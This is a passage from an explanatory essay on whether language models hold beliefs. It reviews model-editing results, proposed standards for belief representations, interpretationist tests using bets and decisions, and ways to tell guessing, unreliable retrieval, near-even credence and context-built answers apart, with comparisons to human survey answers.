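They also edited the models' wrong answers. On Wikidata5m, a new answer carried over to 81% of paraphrases, and agreement between paraphrases rose from 25% to 85%. But the edit also changed the answers to 52% of logically unrelated questions about the same person. For example, changing where someone was educated should not change which awards they won. Agreement between paraphrases can't detect this damage, so it is incomplete evidence that the edit gave the model a particular belief.

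Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in the model's activations instead. They propose four requirements, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for sentences with the same meaning, and for logical combinations of sentences.
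- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

Stability across wordings is part of coherence. A model's internal representation should give the same reading for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup." A model could meet this requirement and still write different answers, because the requirement doesn't cover its output. Coherence also isn't enough to establish belief, because a representation of common opinion could be just as coherent. Changing the representation and checking whether the output changes appropriately would test whether the model uses it.

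Herrmann and Levinstein argue that some sceptics confuse a system's goal with its means when they say a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Natural selection favored reproduction, but people came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, representing truth could help a model predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models do this.

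Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test a rival view known as interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its actions well enough, so there is no need to find a separate internal state. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. A statistical model then estimated a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and predicted the answers to prompts it had not used. For a yes/no decision the prediction is

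logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is log[p/(1 − p)], and a and b describe how the model responds to that prompt. A prompt that makes a model say "yes" too often can have a higher value of a without changing *z*. Two answers may therefore conflict on the surface but reflect the same degree of belief.

The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence that a degree of belief can usefully summarise a capable model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about stored facts, because each prompt contained the details of the case, so a model could work out a patient's risk afresh each time and still be highly predictable.

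Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief changed meaningfully as it reasoned. They suggest it will sometimes be useful to attribute a belief to one running instance of a model, including its conversation so far. Two wordings of a question could then lead to different beliefs in two conversations, even if each conversation was coherent and the model was the same.

### Four explanations of an unstable answer

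Suppose a model sometimes says that Redpath died in Edinburgh and sometimes names another city. It may have stored nothing about her death and be guessing. It may have stored the fact but retrieve it unreliably. It may have a near-even credence, meaning that its degree of belief is almost the same for two cities. Or it may construct an answer from whatever the context suggests, without a settled view beforehand. The explanations predict different results:

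| Explanation | Paraphrases | Response formats | Repeated sampling of one wording | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | Right no more often than guesses about an invented painter | Near chance when options are listed, apart from clues and biases | Scattered answers, unless there is a default | The right city ranks no higher than other plausible ones |
| Stored, unreliably retrieved | Right under some wordings and wrong under others, in a repeatable pattern | Better when the format supplies a reminder, such as the city's name | Mostly steady, but right under some wordings only | The right city ranks high even after a wrong answer |
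| Near-even credence | Switches between the same few cities after small changes | Option order or a yes-bias can decide the answer | A similar split under every wording | Similar scores for the leading cities |
| Constructed for the context | Neutral wordings agree, while suggestive ones move the answer in the direction they suggest | Each format may have its own steady answer | Steady within one context | Readings change with the context |

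Repeated sampling is most useful when combined with rewording. Suppose a tester samples 20 answers for each of ten wordings, and 100 of the 200 answers are "Edinburgh". If about ten of the 20 answers are "Edinburgh" under every wording, this fits a near-even credence. If "Edinburgh" appears 19 times under each of five wordings and once under each of the others, the answer depends on the wording, which fits unreliable retrieval or construction. To separate those two, the tester could compare neutral but unusual wordings with familiar ones that hint at London. If retrieval is unreliable, the model should do worse on the unusual wordings. If the model is constructing its answers, the hints should shift them toward London.

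The first pattern could also come from guessing. A model with a stable credence of 0.5 for each of two cities would give incompatible answers to a repeated question, although *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets such answers as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief. Asking about an invented Scottish painter would help test whether the model is guessing. If it again answered "Edinburgh" half the time, the split would not depend on information about Redpath.

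In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler test for wrong answers that a model gives without expressing doubt. They ask the question again with different wordings, instructions and decoding settings. If any of these produces the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible and call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they treat the knowledge as absent or inaccessible and call the error a "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for errors that vary.

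Labels based on about ten paraphrases largely matched those from the full set of 30, but this stability doesn't rule out lucky guesses, which can inflate this measure as they do any-wording accuracy. For the typical question labelled accessible, the Gemma model answered correctly on only about 17% of the paraphrases and the Llama model on 13%. A model with near-even credence would also pass the test easily.

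Kim and colleagues found that methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This fits the idea that the model can retrieve more of the facts behind semantic illusions. But semantic illusions are also, by definition, errors on questions that the model sometimes gets right, so almost any change to the prompt is more likely to correct them.

Earlier experiments don't support a single explanation for every fact. Sometimes the right answer ranked a close second inside the model, which fits unreliable retrieval. Reordering the options mostly changed the answer when the top options were nearly tied, which fits a near-even credence. Answers that follow a role or a user's claim fit construction. More than one explanation can also hold at once. For example, a model that retrieves only part of what it stored about Redpath may be undecided between two cities,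 and a hint in the question may then settle the answer.

### People's answers also change with wording

People's survey answers shift with the wording of the question, but we still say that people have beliefs, so it may seem unfair to deny beliefs to a model on the same grounds. All three accounts of belief accept part of this objection. Herrmann and Levinstein require enough coherence to make talk of belief useful, and Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as noisy evidence of what underlies it. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* warns that strict definitions would exclude many beliefs that people hold.

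People can also get a question wrong when they know the relevant fact. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah's ark. Kim and colleagues take the name "semantic illusion" from this example. Asking these people who built the ark would show that they know the fact. It is fair to ask a model the same kind of follow-up question, and one wrong answer shouldn't count as proof that it lacks the fact.

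The comparison has limits, though, because many survey questions ask for opinions, which people may not have formed until someone asks. If a person's answer changes, that can be a reason to doubt that they had a settled opinion, just as it can be for a model. But a person who knows a simple fact, such as where a friend was born, won't usually name another city because "was born in" has become "is native to". Elazar and colleagues describe contradictory predictions as an error that people rarely make, although they didn't test people on the patterns they used to test models.

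We also have evidence of what people believe beyond their survey answers. Someone who believes a shop is closed on Sundays will plan around it, mention it to others and be surprised to find it open. Smolin and Wilder's use of decisions and bets is a step toward similar evidence for models. For a stored fact such as Redpath's place of death, a comparable test would check whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never ask for it directly, such as planning a tour of places connected with her life.
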